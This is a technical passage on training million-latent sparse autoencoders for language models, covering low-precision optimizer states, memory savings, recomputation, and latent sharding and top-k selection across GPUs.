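Every recipe with moments of 16 bits or more stays close to fp32, and every recipe with narrower moments and ordinary rounding is at least 23 times worse. Int8 and int4 moments do about equally badly, and fp8 moments do worse than either, so the number of bits doesn't fully explain the difference.

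The recipe with bf16 weights and fp32 moments shrinks only the intermediates, because it keeps an extra fp32 master copy of the weights, to which Adam applies its updates. For a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, the bf16 weights, master copy, bf16 gradient and fp32 moments take 72 GiB, the same as fp32 throughout. Among the recipes that stay close to fp32, only the one with bf16 weights and bf16 moments clearly reduces the permanent arrays, to 36 GiB. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's moments in bf16 to halve optimizer memory in language-model training.

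The failure depends on the size of the activations. On another group of held-out tokens, whose activations are smaller than average, all eleven recipes had 0.94 to 1.24 times the fp32 error. However, larger activations don't always mean a larger penalty. Qwen's sequence-start activations are the largest in the test, but int8 moments made their error only 5.6 times worse.

The probing average barely reflects these errors because such tokens make up a fraction of a percent of text. Only one token in a 1,024-token sequence is in the first position, so even a very large error there adds little to a score averaged over hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. Training loss doesn't include these errors at all, because the runs never train on these positions.

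Researchers commonly exclude the first position from SAE training, as Lieberum and colleagues did, and those who also ignore it in later analysis would not encounter this failure. A system that monitors every token would encounter it at the start of every sequence. Other large or unusual activations may cause the same failure, but the experiment measured only four groups of held-out tokens.

### Why 8-bit moments lose small updates

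Adam changes its moments by small amounts at each step, and a coarse format can round those changes away. An 8-bit optimizer divides each moment array into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. *Phase-HDC* (2026) explains that one scale for the whole array would be worse because moments span many orders of magnitude, and a few extreme entries would use up most of the 8-bit levels.

Suppose the largest second moment in a block is M and int8 offers 127 steps between 0 and M. One step is then about 0.8% of M. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam changes a second moment v by

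```
0.001 × (g² − v)
```

As long as M stays the same, rounding to the nearest level leaves v unchanged unless this change exceeds half the gap between levels, or 0.4% of M. To raise v, g² must exceed it by about four times M. It is even harder for v to fall, because one update can lower it by at most 0.1% of its own value.

A single large gradient makes this worse by raising M, which widens the quantization steps for every other value in the block. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists rare large updates among the things quantization error can interact with. The first moment is less affected because, with β₁ = 0.9, it moves a tenth of the way towards the new gradient at each update, so a difference between the two of 4% of the block's largest value is enough to change the stored value. *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers* (2025) describes the same problem in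 general terms: as β approaches 1, each update adds so little that quantization error easily swamps it.

Stochastic rounding avoids the systematic loss by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities set by the distance to each level. A value of 40.1 steps becomes 41 with 10% probability and 40 with 90% probability, so its average is 40.1. If a moment should rise by a hundredth of a step at each update, stochastic rounding raises it by a full step about once in a hundred updates, while nearest rounding never changes it.

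Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BReD*, work out how these errors build up. Let e be the difference between the stored moment and the exact one, and ε the new rounding error at each step. Then

```
e_next = β·e + ε
average error → b / (1 − β)         (b = average of ε)
variance      → σ² / (1 − β²)       (σ² = variance of ε)
```

For β₂ = 0.999, a small constant rounding bias grows a thousandfold. Stochastic rounding removes this bias but leaves a random error, whose typical size grows by a factor of about 22. For β₁ = 0.9, the bias grows by a factor of 10 and the random error by 2.3. Zhan and colleagues tracked one layer's second moment while training a language model with 120 million parameters. The stored moment drifted away from the exact value under nearest rounding, while the average error stayed near zero under stochastic rounding.

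They also tested 4-bit moments in language-model training, where training with either nearest or stochastic rounding could diverge or give worse results. Their method adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts the same offset when reading the value back. This cuts the worst-case variance to a third of stochastic rounding's, and the method kept perplexity within 0.5 of full-precision training. The int4 recipe in the Goodfire experiment used neither stochastic rounding nor such an offset, so its poor result doesn't rule out 4-bit moments in general, which would save a further 4.5 GiB for a million latents.

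The stochastic rounding in the Goodfire experiment may have acted on the weights rather than the moments. The runs used torchao, a PyTorch library for low-precision training. *Add BF16 stochastic rounding option for optimizers* (gau-nernst, 2024) added a switch to torchao that rounds stochastically when the optimizer writes a new weight back in bf16. The switch applies only to bf16 weights. With ordinary rounding and no fp32 master copy, a bf16 weight does not change if its update is smaller than about a thousandth of its size. chanind-goodfire does not specify whether the experiment used this switch or rounded the moments themselves.

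If the switch produced the benefit, it must have done so through the weights, because int8 moments would still have been rounding to the nearest level. Distorted moments might make Adam's updates so small that rounding to the nearest bf16 weight discards them, while stochastic rounding keeps some. Rounding the weights is not enough to cause the failure by itself, since the recipe with bf16 weights and bf16 moments also has no master copy and reached 1.22×. A run with int8 moments and fp32 weights would help separate the two effects.

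### JumpReLU dictionaries end up with the wrong sparsity

With JumpReLU, the moments of the thresholds were the part most sensitive to lower precision. chanind-goodfire trained the same JumpReLU dictionary three times with the same sparsity coefficient and got 17.3 active latents per token in fp32, 69.8 with int8 moments, and 86.3 with int8 moments and stochastic rounding. These differences were not visible in the training loss. The target was 100, so the fp32 run missed it by the most, but the spread alone makes it impossible to compare the dictionaries at equal sparsity.

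In a shorter test, the number of active latents was 331 with int8 moments throughout, 27.1 with only the thresholds' moments in fp32, and 19.6 with fp32 throughout. The typical threshold update was 1.04 times the learning rate with fp32 moments and 0.078 times with int8 moments, about 13 times smaller. The thresholds start low and have to rise, so updates that are too small leave too many latents active. The test used a single seed, and chanind-goodfire treats this explanation as provisional.

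Each latent has only one threshold, so fp32 moments for the thresholds take just 8 MiB for a million latents, and there is little reason not to use them. Stochastic rounding made the sparsity problem slightly worse, which fits better with rounding that acts only on the weights than with rounding that corrects the thresholds' moments.

### Do the results carry over to wider dictionaries?

The comparison between precisions used 32,768 latents, 32 times fewer than the million-latent run. To argue that the results apply to wider dictionaries, chanind-goodfire trained twelve more dictionaries on Gemma with 32,768 to 524,288 latents and 114 million to 909 million tokens. The dictionaries' probing scores all fell between 0.775 and 0.792. The argument is that since width made no difference to quality, it should not change the effect of precision either.

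I don't find this convincing, because all twelve dictionaries used bf16 weights and int8 moments, so we can't tell from them whether the gap to fp32 grows with width. The flat scores are also weak evidence about width itself, because the smallest detectable difference was 0.028, which is more than the whole range of scores.

On sequence-start tokens, the same twelve dictionaries differed widely, with errors between 8 and 5,508 times their errors on ordinary tokens. This ratio mostly rose with width and with training. Low precision can't explain all of this, because the ratio also rose in fp32, from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17.3 at 131,072. Still, the measurement most sensitive to low precision is also the one that changes most with width, and nobody has compared precisions on it at 524,288 latents or more.

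The sparsity rule affects the results too. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains several nested dictionaries, so the first 2,048 latents must also work as a dictionary on their own. With this rule, int8 moments made the sequence-start error 43 times worse at equal sparsity, and stochastic rounding removed 99% of the excess error. Probing scores also fell by 0.0061, a drop that was measurable because Matryoshka runs vary much less from seed to seed.

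### Evidence from other groups

Using a finished dictionary in bf16 is much safer than training one in low precision. Lieberum and colleagues trained all of Gemma Scope in fp32, then compared running both the dictionary and the language model in fp32 and in bf16. When they put the dictionary's reconstructions back into the language model, its loss increased by nearly the same amount in both formats at each level of sparsity. Finished weights are rounded only once, so errors don't build up over millions of updates as they can during training. For a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, bf16 cuts the dictionary from 18 GiB to 9 GiB.

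In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open problem how far SAEs can be quantized during training. Goodfire's test of low-precision weights and moments in SAE training appears to be the only one published since then. The closest independent work concerns the precision of the data the SAE trains on.

Yeung (2026, *How Small Can We Go?*) saved the activations of GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B in different formats, trained a TopK dictionary on each version and counted how many latents matched those of a dictionary trained on the fp32 activations. A latent matched if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some latent in the other dictionary. On GPT-2, saving the activations in fp16 (another 2-byte format) kept 60.6% of the latents. Changing a millionth of the values by the smallest step that fp32 allows kept only 70.5%, so almost any disturbance changes which latents training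 finds. Yeung therefore used a change of random seed as the baseline, and that kept 23.0%.

By that measure, a 4-bit format with one scale per token scored 15.6%, worse than a change of seed. A few coordinates of an activation vector are much larger than the rest, and they set the scale for the whole vector. Blocks of moments have the same weakness, since one large entry widens the steps for all the others. Rescaling each activation coordinate separately before rounding raised the figure to 38.0% at the same file size.

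Yeung's results also show that reconstruction error is a poor guide to these losses. Among the formats that did better than a change of seed, the share of variance left unexplained rose only from 0.1355 to 0.1361, while the share of matching latents fell from 60.6% to 37.6%. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) similarly reports that quantizing the language model instead can change the activations of SAE latents while the model's predictions remain good.

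Yeung counted only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of each dictionary. Most latents in a very wide dictionary fire far less often than that, so the test leaves out the rare latents that researchers build wide dictionaries to find.

Running the language model in bf16 to produce the activations, as the Goodfire experiment did, also had a small effect. This kept 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points fewer latents than applying an 8-bit format to fp32 activations, but the language model ran 2.2 times faster. With three times as much training, the difference in latents kept was within the noise.

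### Checking the memory savings

At 262,144 latents, bf16 weights with int8 moments take less than half the memory of fp32 and cut chanind-goodfire's time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. At 1,048,576 latents, the low-precision recipes fit on an H100 with recomputation.

| Weights and moments | Moments in storage | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, fp32 | 36.0 GiB | does not fit | – |
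| bf16, bf16 | 18.0 GiB | 54.38 GiB | 0.801 |
| bf16, int8 | 9.14 GiB | 45.54 GiB | 0.802 |
| bf16, int8, stochastic rounding | 9.14 GiB | 45.54 GiB | 0.815 |
| bf16, int4 | 4.78 GiB | 77.25 GiB | 0.987 |

The dictionary has 4.83 billion weights and two moments for each, so going from 2 bytes to 1 byte per moment should save 9.0 GiB. The measured saving is 54.38 − 45.54 = 8.84 GiB. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the scales that int8 needs. The int8 moments occupy 9.14 GiB instead of 9.0 GiB, and a 4-byte scale for every 256 values would account for the extra 0.14 GiB.

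The int4 recipe stores the least data but has the highest peak memory. When torchao updates the weights, it expands both compressed moment arrays to fp32 at the same time, which takes 36 GiB. Expanding one block at a time would avoid this peak. Whether a smaller format lowers peak memory therefore depends on how the optimizer does the update.

In an earlier version of the code, all eleven recipes ran out of memory at the same dictionary width, which hid nearly all the savings. The cause was a few small arrays, such as a bias and a normalization term, that chanind-goodfire had kept in fp32 for numerical safety. Combining a bf16 array with an fp32 one usually gives an fp32 result, so each of these small arrays turned the B × F activations into fp32.

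Converting the small arrays to bf16 just before combining them with the large one fixed the bug and cut peak memory at 262,144 latents from 42.72 GiB to 22.46 GiB. Doubling the width then took 44.63 GiB. Without the fix, it would have taken about 85 GiB, more than the GPU has. This kind of bug raises no error, so comparing the measured peak with the formula is a good way to catch it.

### Recomputing the dictionary in blocks

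Lower precision halves the size of the intermediates, but they still take up most of the memory in the ordinary training step. With 4,096 tokens and a million latents, one bf16 array of pre-activations takes 8 GiB. For the widest runs, chanind-goodfire processed the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents, which need 0.5 GiB per array.

A training step that divides the dictionary into 16 blocks can go through them twice. In the forward pass, the program computes the pre-activations one block at a time and keeps only the B × k largest values found so far. After the last block, it has the same selection as an undivided step. In the backward pass, it recomputes each block's intermediates, uses them for that block's gradients and discards them. The loss and gradients stay the same apart from rounding.

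| Latents | Ordinary step | Recomputed step | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 44.63 GiB, 0.255 s | 22.93 GiB, 0.354 s | 51% | 1.39× |
| 786,432 | 66.80 GiB, 0.384 s | 34.23 GiB, 0.505 s | 51% | 1.31× |

Both rows use bf16 weights and int8 moments. Recomputation halves the memory but increases the run time by 31% to 39%. After subtracting the weights, gradient and moments, the intermediates in each recomputed run equal about 2.3 full B × F arrays in bf16, compared with about eight in the ordinary step. At a million latents, the remaining intermediates take about 18 GiB. Sparse kernels like those of Gao and colleagues may avoid some of this, but chanind-goodfire does not list what the arrays are.

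### A million latents on one GPU

With bf16 weights, int8 moments and recomputation, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on one H100 while Gemma 2 2B ran on the same GPU to supply the activations. Peak memory was 56.50 GiB, and each step took 0.783 seconds. Recomputation alone would not have made the dictionary fit, since an fp32 dictionary with half as many latents needs 56.32 GiB.

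The run lasted 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens. This is long enough to show that the training step fits in memory, but too short to count dead latents, which by the usual definition takes 10 million tokens. The experiment measured quality only up to 524,288 latents.

Bf16 moments also seem to fit on an H100 at this width. They would add 8.84 GiB to the 56.50 GiB, bringing the total to about 65 of 79 GiB. On the evidence so far, I would choose them over int8 because they avoid most of the damage on large activations, although that result comes from a single run.

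Time is a tighter limit than memory here. At 0.783 seconds per 4,096 tokens, processing 500 million tokens would take a little over a day, and processing the 16 billion that Lieberum and colleagues used to train their million-latent dictionaries would take 35 days.

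## When should the batch be split across devices, and when the latents?

A full-length run of the million-latent dictionary takes 35 days on one H100, so speed alone is a reason to use several devices. Splitting the batch and splitting the latents both divide the encoder's arithmetic evenly. They differ in what each device stores and in what the devices send each other, and for wide dictionaries both differences favor splitting the latents.

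The examples below use the million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B (F = 1,048,576, D = 2,304) in fp32, with 4,096 tokens per step unless stated otherwise.

### One step under data parallelism

Each of N devices holds a full copy of the dictionary, its gradient and its optimizer state.

1. The host sends each device B/N activation vectors. With eight devices, that is 512 vectors, or 4.5 MiB.
2. Each device encodes its tokens, applies the sparsity rule, decodes and computes the error, just as a single device would. TopK needs no communication here, because all the pre-activations of a token are on one device.
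3. Each device computes a gradient for all F latents from its own tokens.
4. An all-reduce sums these gradients. Each one has 2·F·D values, which take 18 GiB.
5. Every device runs Adam on the whole dictionary. The copies started out identical and received the same gradient, so they remain identical.

Splitting the batch across N devices shrinks the B × F arrays on each device by a factor of N, but every device still holds all 72 GiB of weights, gradient and moments. The Adam update doesn't get faster either, because each device repeats all of it.

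### One step under latent sharding

Each of S devices holds the weights and moments of F/S latents.

1. The host sends all B activation vectors to every device, 36 MiB each.
2. Each device computes B × F/S pre-activations.
3. Each device applies the sparsity rule to its own latents. JumpReLU needs nothing from the other shards, while TopK needs an extra exchange to find out which values are the largest overall.
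4. Each device adds up its own active decoder columns, weighted by their latents' values. The result is a partial reconstruction, with D values for every token.
5. An all-reduce sums the partial reconstructions, which have B × D values and take 36 MiB. Every device then adds b_dec once and subtracts the input, which gives it the full error e.
6. Each device computes the gradients for its own latents and runs Adam on them.

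Step 6 needs no communication. The gradients for a latent's encoder row and decoder column depend only on the latent's values, its decoder column, the encoder's input and the error e. The latent's shard already has all of these, because it computed the values, stores the column, and received the input from the host and e from the all-reduce. Rescaling the decoder columns to length one needs no communication either, because each column is entirely on one device.

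The one exception is b_dec, which all latents share. When the encoder subtracts b_dec from its input, part of the gradient for b_dec is a sum over all latents, so the shards have to all-reduce D values, or 9 KiB. In the open-source OpenMOSS trainer (code in OpenMOSS's *Models*), the encoder does not subtract b_dec, so each shard can compute the whole gradient for b_dec from e.

OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines* states that devices can efficiently divide the product of an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix along the outer dimensions M and N, or along the shared dimension K. The encoder multiplies a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix, so F is an outer dimension and each shard gets a finished block of the result without any exchange. The decoder multiplies B × F by F × D, so F is the shared dimension. Each shard gets a partial sum the full size of the result, and the devices must exchange these sums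 to add them.

Splitting the weights along D would reverse the two cases. Each device would compute partial sums of all B × F pre-activations, and the all-reduce would carry 16 GiB, 455 times the size of the reconstruction.

The table compares the two schemes on eight devices.

| Per device, eight devices | Data parallelism | Latent sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Latents held | 1,048,576 | 131,072 |
| Weights, gradient and moments | 72 GiB | 9 GiB |
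| Tokens encoded | 512 | 4,096 |
| One array of pre-activations | 2 GiB | 2 GiB |
| Activations received from the host | 4.5 MiB | 36 MiB |
| Main all-reduce | 18 GiB | 36 MiB |

### The ratio of the two transfers

Data parallelism sums 2·F·D values per step and latent sharding sums B·D, so

```
gradient / reconstruction = 2·F·D / (B·D) = 2F/B
```

The size of the language model has no effect on the ratio, because both tensors consist of vectors of length D and D cancels. The gradient has two of these vectors for each latent, and the reconstruction has one for each token.

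| Latents | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 2 |
| 1,048,576 | 512 | 16 |
| 16,777,216 | 8,192 | 256 |

Suppose each device can send 100 GiB per second. In the common ring algorithm for an all-reduce, every device sends nearly twice the size of the tensor (1.75 times with eight devices), so the gradient would take about 0.3 seconds and the reconstruction about 0.6 milliseconds. In the Goodfire experiment, the million-latent step took 0.783 seconds on one H100, so an eighth of its work would take about 0.1 seconds. Under these assumptions, data parallelism would spend three times as long communicating as computing, while latent sharding would spend less than 1% as long. Links inside one machine can be several times faster and links between machines are often slower, but link speed doesn't change the ratio between the two communication times.

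Lieberum and colleagues reached the same conclusion in practice. They say that all-reducing full gradients adds significant overhead, while sharding the latents requires minimal communication between devices.

Data parallelism could send less by skipping the zero rows and columns of the gradient. A batch activates at most B·k latents, so the nonzero rows and columns hold at most 2·B·k·D values, and the ratio becomes at most 2k. With k = 32 and 4,096 tokens, the ratio falls from 512 to at most 64. At 131,072 tokens the bound doesn't help, because 2F/B is already 16. An auxiliary loss for dead latents would also add nonzero rows and columns that the bound doesn't count.

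### What a larger batch changes

The gradient is the same size whether it comes from 4,096 tokens or 131,072, so a larger batch spreads one all-reduce over more tokens. For the million-latent dictionary, data parallelism sends 4.5 MiB of gradient per token at the smaller batch size and 144 KiB at the larger one. Latent sharding sends 9 KiB per token at any batch size. The two methods would send the same amount per token if the batch had twice as many tokens as the dictionary has latents (B = 2F), which is 2.1 million tokens here and 34 million for a dictionary with 16 million latents.

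This is part of the overhead that Gao and colleagues reduce with their 131,072-token batches. Latent sharding also gains from a larger batch, but for different reasons. The Adam update takes the same time per step whatever the batch size, and every message has a small start-up delay regardless of its length.

Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of tokens. A run of 16 billion tokens makes about 122,000 updates with batches of 131,072, compared with nearly four million with batches of 4,096. Gao and colleagues found that batch size matters substantially when compute is fixed, so if latent sharding is available, a project should not use a huge batch only to make data parallelism practical.

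### The limits of latent sharding

Under latent sharding, every device must receive the whole batch. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes this as a general property of tensor parallelism. With eight shards, the hosts send a total of 288 MiB per step, compared with 36 MiB under data parallelism.

Adding shards reduces each device's arithmetic but not the 9 KiB it must receive per token, so this transfer sets a minimum time per step. If the host link carries 10 GiB per second, each device can receive at most about 1.2 million tokens per second. In the Goodfire runs with bf16 weights and int8 moments, one H100 processed about 5,200 tokens per second at a million latents and about 32,000 at 262,144 latents. With perfect scaling, the host link would become the limit at roughly 220 shards for a million latents and 36 for 262,144.

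Narrow dictionaries reach this limit much earlier, which is why Lieberum and colleagues split the batch rather than the latents for their 16,384-latent SAEs. The host can also ease the limit by sending each device a different 1/S of the batch, which the devices then all-gather over their faster link. The all-gather adds about half as much device-to-device traffic as the reconstruction already causes.

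Communication between the shards has a similar floor. For each token, a shard does (F/S) × D multiplications in its encoder and takes part in an all-reduce of D values. Dividing one by the other gives

```
encoder multiplications per value exchanged = F/S
```

which is simply the number of latents on the shard. Adding shards lowers this number until the devices spend much of their time communicating.

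On a device that can do 25 trillion multiply-adds per second and send 25 billion values per second (100 GB/s in fp32), encoding and communicating take equally long at 2,000 latents per shard, because the all-reduce makes the device send about two values for each value of the reconstruction. OpenAI's 512 shards for 16 million latents hold 32,768 latents each, so communication would take about 6% as long as encoding. Splitting a million latents 512 ways would leave only 2,048 per shard, and the devices would spend about half their time communicating. This estimate ignores the backward pass and the selection of the top k, but it suggests that the useful number of shards grows in proportion to the number of latents.

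In a deep network, devices can spend less time waiting on communication by sending one layer's results while they compute the next. In an SAE, they have little to compute in the meantime, because no shard can start on its gradients until it has the full error. Gao and colleagues overlap other work with only the transfers from the host and the encoder's data-parallel communication, and report a small improvement.

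### Combining the two in a grid

A run can split both the batch and the latents by arranging the devices in a grid, called a device mesh, with N data shards along one side and S latent shards along the other. The mesh determines which GPUs hold the pieces of a tensor, and therefore which GPUs have to communicate (ezyang, 2025).

OpenMOSS gives an example with eight GPUs in two rows of four. GPUs 0 to 3 process the first half of the batch and GPUs 4 to 7 the second half. Within each row, every GPU holds a different quarter of the dictionary, and GPUs 0 and 4 hold the same quarter.

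A step then uses both kinds of all-reduce. The four GPUs in a row sum their partial reconstructions, which come to 18 MiB, for their half of the tokens. Each GPU then has a gradient for its quarter of the latents, computed from half of the batch. GPUs 0 and 4 sum their gradients, as do 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. Each gradient takes 4.5 GiB.

The same eight devices allow four arrangements.

| Data shards × latent shards | Weights, gradient and moments | Activations from the host | Reconstruction all-reduce | Gradient all-reduce |
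|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 72 GiB | 4.5 MiB | none | 18 GiB |
| 4 × 2 | 36 GiB | 9 MiB | 9 MiB | 9 GiB |
| 2 × 4 | 18 GiB | 18 MiB | 18 MiB | 4.5 GiB |
| 1 × 8 | 9 GiB | 36 MiB | 36 MiB | none |

All figures are per device, and one array of pre-activations takes 2 GiB in every arrangement. Going from 2 data shards × 4 latent shards to 1 × 8 removes a 4.5 GiB all-reduce and doubles the 18 MiB one. More data shards improve only the host-link figure, so Lieberum and colleagues advise using as few as that link allows.

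The case for sharding the latents is stronger for dictionaries that cover several layers of a language model at once. The input batch grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights grows with the square of that number, because latents that read from one layer can have separate decoder weights for the others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. They split the decoder weights across many devices and kept data sharding to a minimum to avoid the gradient all-reduces.

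### Why not pipeline parallelism or FSDP?

Developers of large language models commonly use two other methods. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different devices, which work on different pieces of the batch at the same time. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it, processes different data on each device and also splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state across the devices. Each device gathers a layer's full weights from the others before using the layer, then discards the gathered weights.

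Gao and colleagues write that neither method applies to SAEs because SAEs have so few layers. They give no further argument, but the arithmetic supports most of the claim.

A two-layer network allows at most two pipeline stages, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. With the million-latent dictionary, each device would hold 36 GiB of weights, gradients and moments. The devices would exchange very little data, since for each token the encoder's device would send the activation vector and k positions and values, and get back k gradient values. But the encoder's device would do the one dense multiplication, which is much of the compute, and hold all the pre-activations, while the decoder's device would be idle much of the time.

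Deep models also have uneven pipeline stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the last stage of its pipeline became the bottleneck because it also had to compute the output and the loss. With dozens of layers, engineers can even out the stages by moving a layer or two. An SAE has no layers to move, and splitting it into two stages can't cut the memory per device by more than half.

A pipeline would run, but on at most two devices. Splitting the encoder further would mean splitting its latents, which is latent sharding.

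FSDP saves the most memory when each layer is a small part of the model. In a network with 80 equal layers, gathering one layer temporarily adds about 1/80 of the weights to a device's memory. In an SAE, the encoder alone is half of the weights. With eight devices and a million latents, each device would hold 9 GiB permanently and about 18 GiB more while it worked with one full matrix and its gradient. The total of about 27 GiB is much less than the 72 GiB that plain data parallelism needs, but three times the 9 GiB that latent sharding needs.

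At OpenAI's largest size, 16,777,216 latents, one fp32 weight matrix takes 64 MiB for each coordinate of the activation vector. The matrix therefore exceeds an H100's 79 GiB of usable memory once the activation dimension D is above about 1,270. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has a D nearly twice that large.

A program could get around the depth problem by treating blocks of latents as layers and gathering one block at a time. Training would then fit in memory, but the traffic would not fall. In each step the devices would still gather all 2·F·D weights and later sum all 2·F·D gradient values. An all-reduce consists of the same two movements, so FSDP sends at least as much data as plain data parallelism, and its traffic is likewise 2F/B times that of latent sharding. With 16 million latents and a batch of 131,072 tokens, that ratio is 256.

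The number of layers is therefore the whole explanation for pipelines but only part of it for FSDP. The rest is that a wide dictionary has far more latents than a batch has tokens, so moving the data to the weights takes less communication than moving the weights to the data.

### Smaller exchanges

Several common additions to the training recipe need further communication under latent sharding. Most are tiny, but two of them involve whole reconstructions.

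Gao and colleagues had to clip gradients to keep their GPT-4 dictionaries from diverging at higher learning rates. Clipping scales the whole gradient down when its length exceeds a limit, and that length depends on every shard. Suppose the limit is 4.5 and the gradients on two shards have lengths 3 and 4. Neither exceeds the limit, but the full gradient has length 5, so both shards should scale theirs by 0.9. To compute the full length, each shard squares and sums its own gradient entries, an all-reduce adds up the results, and every shard takes the square root.

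The exchange involves one number. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components.distributed.grad_utils* also combines a single value across GPUs, whether it clips by the largest entry or by a length like the one above. In a grid, the devices have to sum gradients across data shards before computing the length, because the length of a sum is not the sum of the lengths. With clipping, no shard can begin its Adam update until the common length is available.

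The usual JumpReLU penalty on the number of active latents needs no exchange. It adds the same amount for each active latent, so the gradient for one latent's threshold doesn't depend on the others. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty that pulls the number towards a target L*:

```
penalty per token = λ · (2/L*) · (number of active latents − L*)²
```

The derivative contains the difference between the actual number and the target, so each shard needs the total across all shards. The shards all-reduce one count per token, or 16 KiB for the batch.

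McDougall and colleagues add a penalty on latents that fire too often. A latent's firing frequency is an average over tokens, so under pure latent sharding each shard can compute it for its own latents without communication. In a grid, the data shards must average the frequencies of the F/S latents they share, or 1 MiB of data with four latent shards. OpenMOSS's trainer does this for a similar penalty, averaging first on each device and then across the data shards.

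The auxiliary loss for dead latents adds 10% to compute but doubles the main exchange between shards, from 36 MiB to 72 MiB. The dead latents lie on different shards, so the shards have to all-reduce a second set of B × D values. The shards also have to choose the largest dead latents for each token and, in a grid, combine their records of which latents have fired on any data shard. OpenMOSS's code gathers the full list of dead-latent flags just to count them, though summing one count per shard would be enough.

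Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries, which McDougall and colleagues also train, multiply the main exchange. The shards need a separate reconstruction error for each nested dictionary. They can get these errors by grouping the latents that each dictionary adds to the next smaller one, summing each group's contribution across shards, and adding up the groups locally:

```
reconstruction of level m = b_dec + group 1 + group 2 + … + group m
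```

With five levels, this takes five all-reduces of 36 MiB each, 180 MiB in total, which reduces the advantage over data parallelism from a factor of 512 to about 100.

If each shard holds a contiguous range of latents, the smallest dictionary can end up entirely on one device. Its latents have to describe every token on their own, so they tend to fire often, and that device would do more of the decoding than the others. Assigning latents to the shards in turn spreads this work evenly and doesn't change the result.

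## How do the devices agree on which latents are the top k?

TopK keeps the k largest of a token's F pre-activations, but under latent sharding each device holds only the pre-activations of its own latents. If k is 4 and one device holds the values 9, 7 and 6, it needs information about the values on the other devices to determine whether all three are in the top k.

To find its share of the top k, each shard needs only one number per token, the k-th largest pre-activation across all latents. It compares its own values with this cutoff and keeps those that reach it. Sending all the pre-activations to every device would be simpler, but with 4,096 tokens and a million latents they would take up 16 GiB on each device and undo much of the benefit of sharding.

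Gao and colleagues note that without the encoder's bias, a TopK dictionary is equivalent to a JumpReLU dictionary whose threshold changes with every token so that exactly k latents are active. The devices therefore only have to agree on each token's threshold.

### The exact method

The devices can find the cutoff in four steps.

1. Each shard finds the k largest pre-activations among its own F/S latents, for every token.
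2. An all-gather gives every device the values of all these candidates, S × k per token.
3. Each device finds the k-th largest of the gathered values.
4. Each shard keeps the candidates that reach this cutoff and sets its other latents to zero.

Suppose k = 4 and there are two shards. The largest values on shard A are 9, 7, 6 and 1, and those on shard B are 8, 3, 2 and 0. The fourth largest of the eight is 6, so shard A keeps 9, 7 and 6, and shard B keeps 8.

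This method always finds the global top k. If a latent is among the k largest in the whole dictionary, at most k − 1 latents have larger values. At most k − 1 latents on its own shard can then be larger, so it must be in that shard's local top k. The candidates therefore include the global top k, and the k-th largest candidate is the k-th largest pre-activation overall.

The proof assumes that no two values are equal at the cutoff. Equal values are rare in fp32 but common in the much coarser bf16. Every device holds the same gathered list, so they can break ties with any fixed rule, such as choosing the value from the lower-numbered shard.

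The shards only need to exchange their candidates' values, because each shard already has the indices and decoder columns of its own candidates. The backward pass needs no further selection, since gradients flow only to the latents that each shard kept.

Software for running language models solves the same problem with k = 1. To choose the most likely next token, it has to find the largest score over the whole vocabulary, which may be split across GPUs. In vLLM, an open library for serving language models, the *logits processor* has each GPU find its own largest score and gathers only these scores and their positions. vLLM needs the positions because every GPU has to know which token scored highest.

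### What the exact method costs

Each device ends up with B × S × k values. For k = 128, which Gao and colleagues use to compare sparsity rules, eight shards and 131,072 tokens, this comes to

```
131,072 × 8 × 128 × 4 bytes = 512 MiB
```

With Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions for the same batch take 1,152 MiB. The reconstruction all-reduce also has to send nearly two values for each value in its result, while an all-gather sends about one. The traffic for selection relative to the traffic for reconstruction is therefore

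```
selection / reconstruction = k·S / (2·D)
```

which is 22% here. The ratio grows with the number of shards, because each new shard adds k candidates per token even though the number of winners stays the same. At 36 shards the two exchanges are equally large. With 512 shards, each device would gather 32 GiB per step, and selection would need 14 times as much traffic as reconstruction.

The selection also adds a second point where all devices must wait for each other, because no shard can decode until it has the cutoff.

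### Sending fewer candidates

The devices discard most of the values they gather. With eight shards, they exchange 1,024 candidates per token to find the top 128, and each shard holds only 16 of those 128 on average.

Gao and colleagues reduce the waste by truncating to "a capacity factor of 2 per shard". If this limit applies to each token, a shard sends at most twice its expected share of the top k, or 2k/S candidates. With k = 128 and eight shards, each shard sends 32 values instead of 128, and the gathered total falls from 512 MiB to 128 MiB. The total stays at 128 MiB as shards are added, because each one sends proportionally fewer candidates.

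The cap changes the result when a shard has more of the top k latents than it can send. In the two-shard example, a cap of two candidates per shard would gather 9 and 7 from shard A and 8 and 3 from shard B. The latent with value 3 would then be selected as the fourth largest instead of the one with value 6.

How often this happens depends on how the winners spread across the shards. If each winner falls on a random shard, the number of winners on one shard follows a binomial distribution:

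```
winners on a shard     ~ Binomial(k, 1/S),  average k/S
winners lost per token = S × average of max(0, winners − 2k/S)
```

This distribution has a standard deviation of about √(k/S). With eight shards, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is about 4, so the cap of 32 is about four standard deviations above the average. With 128 shards, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the cap of 2 is only one standard deviation above the average.

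The table gives results calculated from this model for k = 128 and a capacity factor of 2. Gao and colleagues do not report any such figures.

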